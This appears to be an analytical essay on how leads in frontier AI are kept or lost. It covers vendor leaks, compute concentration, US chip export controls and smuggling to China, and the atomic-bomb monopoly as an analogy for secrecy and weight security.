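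Scale AI worked for most of the leading American developers until Meta bought a stake in it in June 2025. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back, and OpenAI ended its work with Scale, which it had already been reducing. Customers gave Scale confidential data and sometimes prototypes of unreleased products, and these companies feared Meta would learn what they were working on. Scale said it would stay independent and protect its customers' information. In July it cut 14 percent of its staff, while competitors such as Surge AI and Mercor picked up work.

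No public evidence shows that Meta learned any rival's secrets this way. The customers left because of the risk, which they could do because other vendors were ready to take the work. Anthropic has a similar reason to worry about renting chips from Google and xAI, which compete with it, but it has expanded both deals. A cloud provider usually sees less of its customer's work than a data vendor does, and a developer that gave up hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026 would have had trouble replacing them.

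A vendor can also expose its customers' work by accident. In the same month as the Meta deal, Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale's project documents in online files that anyone with the link could open. The documents covered confidential work for Google, Meta and xAI.

The more serious case came in spring 2026, when hackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. One of the companies affected was Mercor, whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether its training data had been exposed. Outsiders don't know what the hackers got or whether any competing developer saw it. But a thief with one vendor's files could learn a good deal about what several leading developers were training their models to do,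 without breaking into any of the developers.

### When suppliers widen the gap

Suppliers that sell to everyone who can pay narrow the gap between rivals only while they have enough to sell. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. A chip designer can therefore get more logic production by outbidding makers of phone chips, but for more memory it mostly has to wait for new factories.

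Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Big customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines to go in them. Small developers can't make such an offer, and neither can most of the cloud providers they rent from.

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's total in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use, but they have signed long contracts for large amounts. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have more than ten in 2027.

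The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers the two leaders the most likely cause. A follower with a fixed budget that rents at the going rate gets about 23 percent fewer hours than before. A leader that fixed its price in an earlier contract still gets the same number of hours, so the compute gap grows even if neither company spends more.

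The two leaders probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 percent and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, then after $t$ years they have

$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which passes 40 percent after about two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Long before 80 percent, the leaders would be taking chips that followers now rent.

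Google seems best placed to escape shared suppliers because it has designed its own AI chips for over a decade. It still depends on TSMC and the memory makers, but it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's profit margin or queue for Nvidia's chips. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to roughly five million H100s.

But Google sells much of this advantage. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which runs Gemini for companies but also serves outside customers, including Anthropic. Search, advertising and other products use part of the rest. Epoch AI therefore can't tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according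 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Google kept them all, DeepMind might well have more compute than any other developer. Google apparently values the income, and its stake in Anthropic, more than that lead.

### American export controls

Suppliers have little reason to close this channel themselves, because they would lose customers. The United States has tried to close it for China. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country in October 2022, and a year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Other measures cover memory and chipmaking machines. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American rules largely ended that trade shortly afterward.

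The policy has since changed several times. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It relented in July, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. A rule published in the Federal Register the following month lets officials approve sales case by case. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and the seller must show that the sales won't take chips or factory capacity away from Americans.

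The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that this could let up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of all the chips Chinese factories could make in a year. By the end of May the United States had cleared around ten Chinese buyers, but none had received H200s because Beijing hadn't given its own approval (investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026)). The Chinese government wants its companies to support domestic chipmakers, so for a time both governments were restricting the same trade.

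Chinese companies could also put the chips outside China. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country, though data centers already running could continue to operate. Many exporters had apparently assumed they did not need one after the government stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that an industry source told Reuters hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime.

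Under the guidance, Chinese developers could still rent chips in someone else's data center in Malaysia or Singapore. In August, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, American officials began mapping these rentals, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. A new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get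 a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which comes to 15,832 units. The limit is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

DeepSeek's V3 cluster had 2.7 times that much. A Chinese developer could still rent enough for small experiments, but not for a large training run in one data center. It could try spreading the work over several, but the rule adds together any that are networked to work as one.

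*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows about the final user, and a customer can hide its Chinese parent by setting up a separate company. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would bring these remote rentals under export control law.

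### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two calculations. The first starts with the roughly 280,000 that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, discounts claims that may be wrong, and scales up the total for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by each one's estimated sales, which gives about 700,000. The range is wide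 mainly because the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

Two cases make up most of the reported total. American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspectors accounted for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nvidia says it hasn't found proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, and the Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

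Trade statistics point the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, that would be equivalent to around 1.3 million H100s, twice Epoch's central figure, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. Customs figures also count ordinary servers that anyone may export, so Nanos and colleagues use price to tell them apart. Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

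### How much compute the controls have cost China

Estimates of China's compute differ mostly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and foreign chips rented over the internet, and estimates the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. A second ChinaTalk analyst independently reached almost the same number by estimating how much computing China's AI services would need.

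These figures don't show what China would have had without the controls, but a rough estimate is possible. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept that share of all the Nvidia computing power sold by the end of 2025, they would have had the equivalent of 2.6 to 3.3 million H100s. Their legal purchases and domestic chips came to about 1.2 million. Smuggling brought the total to nearly 1.9 million, and rentals may have made up most of the remaining difference. So the controls seem to have more than halved what Chinese companies could buy openly, but reduced the compute they could actually use by much less. Chinese demand might have grown faster than anyone else's, in which case the true loss is larger. Smuggled chips also cost more and come without the manufacturer's support.

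The loss will probably grow. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Its large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. China therefore depends on foreign chips, and their supply was tightening even before the November rule. Nvidia had imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Since then, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have frozen loans for data centers with Chinese tenants.

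After four years of controls, Chinese developers are on average not much more than seven months behind. The controls may still be one reason they haven't caught up, since Ho thinks the lag has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has. If Ho is right, cutting off rented chips should lengthen the lag. The effect would take some months to appear because developers can finish training runs on the chips they already have, so the first real evidence should come from Chinese models released in 2027.

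## Could government secrecy have kept an AI lead? The atomic bomb as a test

The United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself by controlling the know-how and a scarce input, uranium. It built the bomb in secret during the Second World War, and by the end of the war it and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Its monopoly lasted 49 months, from the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Governments today control AI far less tightly, so the bomb is a useful guide to what strict secrecy can achieve.

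### What the government kept secret

Scientists published the basic idea before any government thought to hide it. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split (fission), and published the finding almost immediately. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that each split might set off others in a chain reaction, and urged colleagues to keep quiet. But a team in Paris published the key measurements in March and April 1939. After that, nobody could have contained the news, as Ord (2022) concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

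Szilard had more success in the United States, where Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish findings on the use of graphite in reactors. German physicists wrongly rejected graphite after testing impure samples. They relied instead on heavy water, but never had enough of it. Luck also helped, because other countries apparently missed work on graphite that Soviet scientists had published.

General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, let people know only what their own work required. Tens of thousands of workers ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, without knowing what the uranium was for. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the main exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let scientists there talk across divisions because the hardest problems involved several fields. So the laboratory with the most valuable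 secrets had the loosest restrictions on sharing information internally, and several Soviet spies worked there.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project. Groves expected the scientists to disperse and talk, and wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing. The report explained how to separate uranium and build reactors. It left out implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, in which surrounding explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction takes off. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

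Withholding information can itself reveal secrets. The first printing of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission stop the chain reaction, but the second printing omitted it. Soviet readers compared the two and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. During the war, they had also noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing in journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

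### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in August 1944 and worked on the core of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description and a detailed diagram of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had described implosion to Soviet agents in October 1944. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focused the blast inward. In 2019 historians identified a fourth spy at the project, Oscar Seborer (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

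Investigators exposed Fuchs and Greenglass only in 1950, after the Soviet test, and the government never prosecuted Hall. One Soviet participant estimated that the espionage yielded about 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

Stolen documents were awkward to use because Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. According to a Carnegie Corporation account (1995) that draws on the historian David Holloway, he instead suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists investigated them for themselves. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project from years of secret reports, but felt no urgency even on the eve of Trinity. They greatly expanded their own project only after Hiroshima proved publicly that the bomb worked, much as Moonshot changed its priorities after OpenAI launched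 o1.

### How long people expected the monopoly to last

Forecasts from the time differed by more than fifteen years.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait or date |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American war research | September 1944 | 3–4 years for a capable country to reach the American position |
| General Groves | 1945 | About 20 years |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 5 years for a determined country |
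| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| British intelligence | Late 1940s | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 and August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The scientists came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Bethe and Seitz asked how long a competent country would need to repeat the American work, while Groves put great weight on Soviet backwardness and the shortage of uranium.

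*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the CIA grew more confident and less accurate. The agency issued its last forecast before the Soviet test with five days to go. According to the National Security Archive, its analysts repeated the mid-1953 date three days before President Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested a bomb.

The CIA had good evidence that its date was wrong. Making uranium metal requires very pure calcium, and in early 1947 a source at a factory in eastern Germany reported that the factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Each monthly shipment was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, but pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union didn't have that much uranium. Analysts trusted the surveys, not knowing that Soviet miners were already working deposits in the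 Urals.

### What set the delay

By the usual estimate, spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Soviet physicists had their own design but chose to copy the American bomb first because they knew it would work. They tested their own design in September 1951, which fits Holloway's estimate.

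A bomb needs both a working design and enough plutonium, so the date of the first test depends on which takes longer:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{design}},\, T_{\text{plutonium}})$$

Suppose producing the plutonium would take four years in any case, and stolen documents cut the design work from five years to three. The test would come one year sooner, not two. If the plutonium took five years, the documents would save no time.

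Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50 percent or more. Kurchatov reckoned that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. That uranium may have saved as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying. This is good but not conclusive evidence that a lack of uranium held the Soviets back more than a lack of information did, because the spies also helped with plutonium. In March 1943 they reported that a reactor could make plutonium and that it could be used in a bomb. The Soviets might otherwise have learned this only from the Smyth Report.

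### Why a diagram wasn't enough

Even with Fuchs's diagram, Soviet scientists took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to build the original. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi tried to explain such delays in a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes.

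Much of what bomb designers know is tacit. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needs about five years to become useful, and one designer who tried to write a textbook on bomb design gave up. Manufacturing was just as difficult. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. The team had to work out how to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws and how to set them off at the same instant.

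Hiring experienced people didn't remove the problem. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, who remembered more than anyone. Britain still spent five years on its own bomb after American law cut off cooperation in 1946. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the atomic programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff.

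| Country | Start | First test | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

All these countries took longer than the United States to build a bomb, although they knew it was possible. But each also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and some had less money or less urgency, so the table can't show how much of the delay came from a lack of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this.

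Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, avoids most of that difficulty because it could draw on the national stock of bomb material and read Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, which may also explain the failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi also note that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked. Dennis seems right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

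### Whether the monopoly was decisive

For most of the 49 months the United States had few bombs. Declassified figures give the stockpile as follows.

| Year | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It didn't expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. If the committee was right, the American atomic monopoly was not a decisive lead even in its last months.

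The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for international control. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, and that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The American monopoly made the offer hard to accept, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project while only the United States had bombs.

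Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. *The Abruptness of Nuclear Weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the mathematician John von Neumann's support for preventive war and suggests that the United States probably had a decisive advantage but did not use it. Truman's government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a major policy paper of April 1950, argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and that it probably wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender.

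The post's narrower suggestion, that the United States could have stopped the Soviets from getting the bomb, is harder to dismiss. Stopping them might have taken less than a full victory, but American intelligence couldn't tell how far the Soviet project had got, and its forecasts implied there was no need to hurry.

### Other strategic technologies

Four years was an unusually long gap between the first country to develop a strategic technology and the second. Bostrom compared six such technologies in *Superintelligence*. The table gives approximate gaps, based on the dates of first tests or launches where those are well known.

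| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About 1 year |
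| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The gap between the first American and Soviet fusion bombs depends on what counts as a fusion bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953 got most of its power from fission. Ord dates the first true Soviet fusion bomb to 1955, which makes the gap about three years.

The later gaps were mostly shorter than the first, except for the one for the missile with several warheads. By then both countries had large weapons and rocket programmes, so neither had to build an industry from nothing. The leading AI developers are in a similar position, since most already have the staff, data centers and software to try a rival's new technique.

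### Three dates for an AI secret

To repeat the atomic monopoly, the US government would have had to classify AI research. It can readily classify work it owns or funds, but stopping private publication is harder. In 1979 it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It failed, and the lawsuit drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm parts of it. To keep a company's own AI research secret, the government would probably have needed new laws or control of the company.

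In 2017, the obvious thing to keep secret would have been the Transformer paper and its code, but much of the basis for it was already public. Researchers in Montreal had published the attention mechanism in 2014, and in May 2017 Facebook published a translation network that, like the Transformer, avoided processing words one at a time. A rival might have reached the Transformer within a year or two, though that is a guess. To keep it secret, officials would also have had to recognise that a paper about translation was important.

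Keeping the transformer secret would have hurt Americans first, because OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model within a year of its publication. Secrecy would have cost Google little revenue, as the company wasn't yet selling such models. Staffing would have been a bigger problem, because six of the paper's eight authors were born outside the United States, and a project that required American citizenship would have excluded some of the people it most needed.

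By 2020 the government could have classified OpenAI's scaling curves and the results of GPT-3. But Baidu had published scaling curves in 2017, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were already building large language models. Huawei announced a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, which gives a rough idea of how much hiding it could have delayed competitors. DeepMind and Google would have been among the first companies hurt by the secrecy.

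A government could easily have paid for the project, since GPT-3 cost very little by the standards of government research programmes, but it would have had difficulty replacing GPT-3's users. OpenAI began selling access in June 2020, and by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using the model. Developers found uses that a closed laboratory might have missed, and their demand helped to show investors that larger models were worth funding.

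OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched ChatGPT on 30 November. A government could have hidden both. But by then OpenAI had published its method for training models with human feedback, DeepMind had published its Chinchilla paper, and Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing had also released the weights of a 130-billion-parameter model in August.

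The main thing left to hide was the demand for chatbots. Hiding it could have done a good deal to protect the lead, since DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. But it would also have been the most expensive secret to keep, because OpenAI would have had to hold ChatGPT back. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft soon promised OpenAI a further investment reported at $10 billion. Foreign staff were also no less important than they had been to the bomb project. By the think tank MacroPolo's count, about as many leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China as from the United States.

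The government could have afforded to replace private money. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year, which would now be roughly $120 billion. That is about three times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. Persuading Congress to spend that much would have been harder in 2017 or 2020, before products had shown what the research was worth, but each year of waiting left fewer secrets to keep.

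### The case for locking down the laboratories

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript calling for much stricter secrecy. Its chapter *Lock Down the Labs* complains that AI companies compare their security with that of ordinary start-ups when they should compare it with that of key defense projects. Aschenbrenner argued that stealing weights would matter most once models became extremely capable, but that companies were already developing the methods behind those models. He said protecting them would require isolated data centers, strict staff vetting and research inside secure facilities, with the government's help.

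Aschenbrenner justifies accepting these drawbacks in another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail", where he claims that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compares the situation to the start of the atomic era. He also wants the lead to be large enough for the leader to slow down and deal with safety problems.

Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the prediction of human-level AI by about 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Rapid progress since then has weakened that objection but hasn't settled whether the date was right.

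The objections about what secrecy can achieve are stronger. Ord guesses that even a group as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years of each breakthrough, and concludes that safety research can't wait until the last moment. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to prevent theft by a state would slow research considerably, including safety research. If tight security halved the leader's pace, a follower that kept its own pace could close the gap without stealing anything.

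A government project would also inherit existing supply-chain weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* points out that most AI chips come from Taiwan and that data centers contain foreign components that could be used for spying or sabotage. Making the chips and components domestically would take years, and the leader might lose much of its advantage in the meantime.

### Securing the weights

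Weights are easier to guard than ideas because the files are large. If a data center's outgoing connection were limited to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 16 days to send out Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights, and monitoring software could look for such transfers. The formula for GRPO is short enough to fit in a text message, and a researcher can memorize it.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, described 38 ways to attack a developer and set out five security levels. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states when they make stealing the weights a top priority. Measures included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and encrypting the weights while chips were using them. RAND judged that companies couldn't reach the fifth level soon and would need help from government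 security agencies to reach it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes how more than 50 people from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centers and national security are working on a technical plan to prepare for that level. Even ordinary precautions need improvement. Google, for example, was slow to discover Linwei Ding's copying.

Good security for weights would block the theft of a complete model, but it wouldn't stop researchers from changing employers or rivals from training on a model's answers.

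### What governments have done

By December 2026 the United States had not put its frontier developers under military control or classified their research as a whole. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build human-level AI. In November 2025 the Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that programme uses AI and government data to speed up scientific research and is not a secret effort to build the leading model.

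Security policy has been less consistent. The Biden administration's rule on exporting weights would have set standards for storing them, but the next administration withdrew it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised high-security data centers for military and intelligence work and help for companies against spies, but it also encouraged open weights. In 2026 the government briefly put export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI decided to withhold their methods for attacking cryptography. This came closer to atomic secrecy, but it covered only one discovery, which both companies already had.

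China also seems to want to keep its know-how at home. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and in October 2026 China proposed export controls.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Scarce chips resemble scarce uranium in that a follower could learn the method long before it had enough material to use it. Forecasts of Chinese progress based on official chip counts could repeat the CIA's mistake, because Chinese companies have smuggled and rented chips that export figures don't show, just as the Soviets found uranium that Western surveys had missed. But the comparison is imperfect, because uranium was only one of the limits on the Soviet bomb, and companies can rent chips abroad without having to possess them, as a bomb-maker must possess uranium.

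Hiroshima and ChatGPT were both public demonstrations that showed rivals a large investment could pay off. Secrecy is a harder choice for an AI company, because it has to show people its model in order to sell it, while the Manhattan Project had one customer and needed no revenue.

Tacit knowledge seems to delay AI developers less than it delayed bomb designers. DeepSeek matched o1-preview in a little over four months, whereas Livermore took two and a half years to get its first successful test, even though it had full access to Los Alamos's documents. An AI team can run many small experiments in a week and use software that already contains much of the field's know-how. Bomb designers could rarely carry out a full test, and each test destroyed the device.

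Theft could also help an AI rival much more than it helped the Soviet Union. Even with Fuchs's diagram, the Soviets still had to build reactors, make plutonium and learn to cast explosives. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and could run it on rented chips, so protecting weights is more urgent than protecting any single blueprint was in 1945.

Atomic bombs also become obsolete more slowly than AI models. A bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, so the Soviets ended the monopoly by matching it. An AI follower has to catch up with models that keep improving, and a four-year-old model is of little use at the frontier. For the same reason, a 49-month lead in AI would be enormous, about seven times the average Chinese lag. The Manhattan Project got that much time with wartime powers, a single national effort and a rival that had to build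 an industry from scratch. An AI project would have none of these advantages unless governments created them.

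## Would closing the channels produce a decisive lead?

The United States might be able to gain a long lead in AI without a second Manhattan Project if it cut off the channels that keep Chinese developers close. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes this case with two scenarios. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese developers out of foreign data centers that use restricted chips, and curbs distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves these channels open or loosens its chip controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind, while Beijing puts them to use faster at home and wins customers abroad with low prices.

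Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, and it gives no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months. It also stops short of calling such a lead decisive. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which a large lead would let democracies set the rules for AI. To get from closed channels to a decisive lead, one has to accept four premises:

1. Followers stay close mainly because of these channels.
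2. Governments and companies can close enough of them at once.
3. Closing them slows the followers more than the leader.
4. The resulting gap is large enough, for long enough, to be decisive.

### Two ways to be five months behind

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, showed how a technology gap can hold steady while both sides advance. They wanted to explain why better-educated farmers adopt new methods sooner. In their model, the technology people use improves in proportion to its distance from the best technology known. A follower's progress therefore slows as it catches up, because it has less left to adopt. The gap settles where the follower improves as fast as the frontier.

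Nelson and Phelps's follower invents nothing. AI followers do their own research, which takes a second term. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress each month. The follower makes $r$ months of progress by itself, plus $d$ for every month it is behind. A gap of $g$ months then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 1 - r - d\,g$$

and settles at $(1-r)/d$. Chips count towards $r$, because the follower uses them for its own research, so $d$ covers only the channels that carry know-how or capability.

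Suppose a dependent follower has $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, while a self-reliant one has $r = 0.9$ and $d = 0.02$. Both settle five months behind the leader, but the dependent follower gets half its progress from the leader and the self-reliant one gets a tenth. If every know-how channel closed, $d$ would fall to zero and each gap would grow by $1-r$ months per month. Two years later, the dependent follower would be 17 months behind and the self-reliant one 7.4. The observed gap is therefore not enough to tell how much the channels matter.

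If a leader stopped, we would learn more about how much a follower borrows from it, because the follower would have less and less to borrow as it caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model to estimate this share from the time a follower would need to catch a halted leader. If a follower six months behind would need twelve months, the model implies that about 80 percent of its current progress comes from the leader. With the same catch-up time, the share is 94 percent for a follower four months behind and 58 percent for one eight months behind. But the twelve months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it hasn't been tested because no leader has stopped.

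The closest case to closed channels is GPT-4's long stay at the top of the ECI. Chinese developers took fourteen months to pass it. If they were only six months behind when it came out, that suggests they depended heavily on the channels. But nobody knows how far behind they were, and OpenAI was still doing research that could leak.

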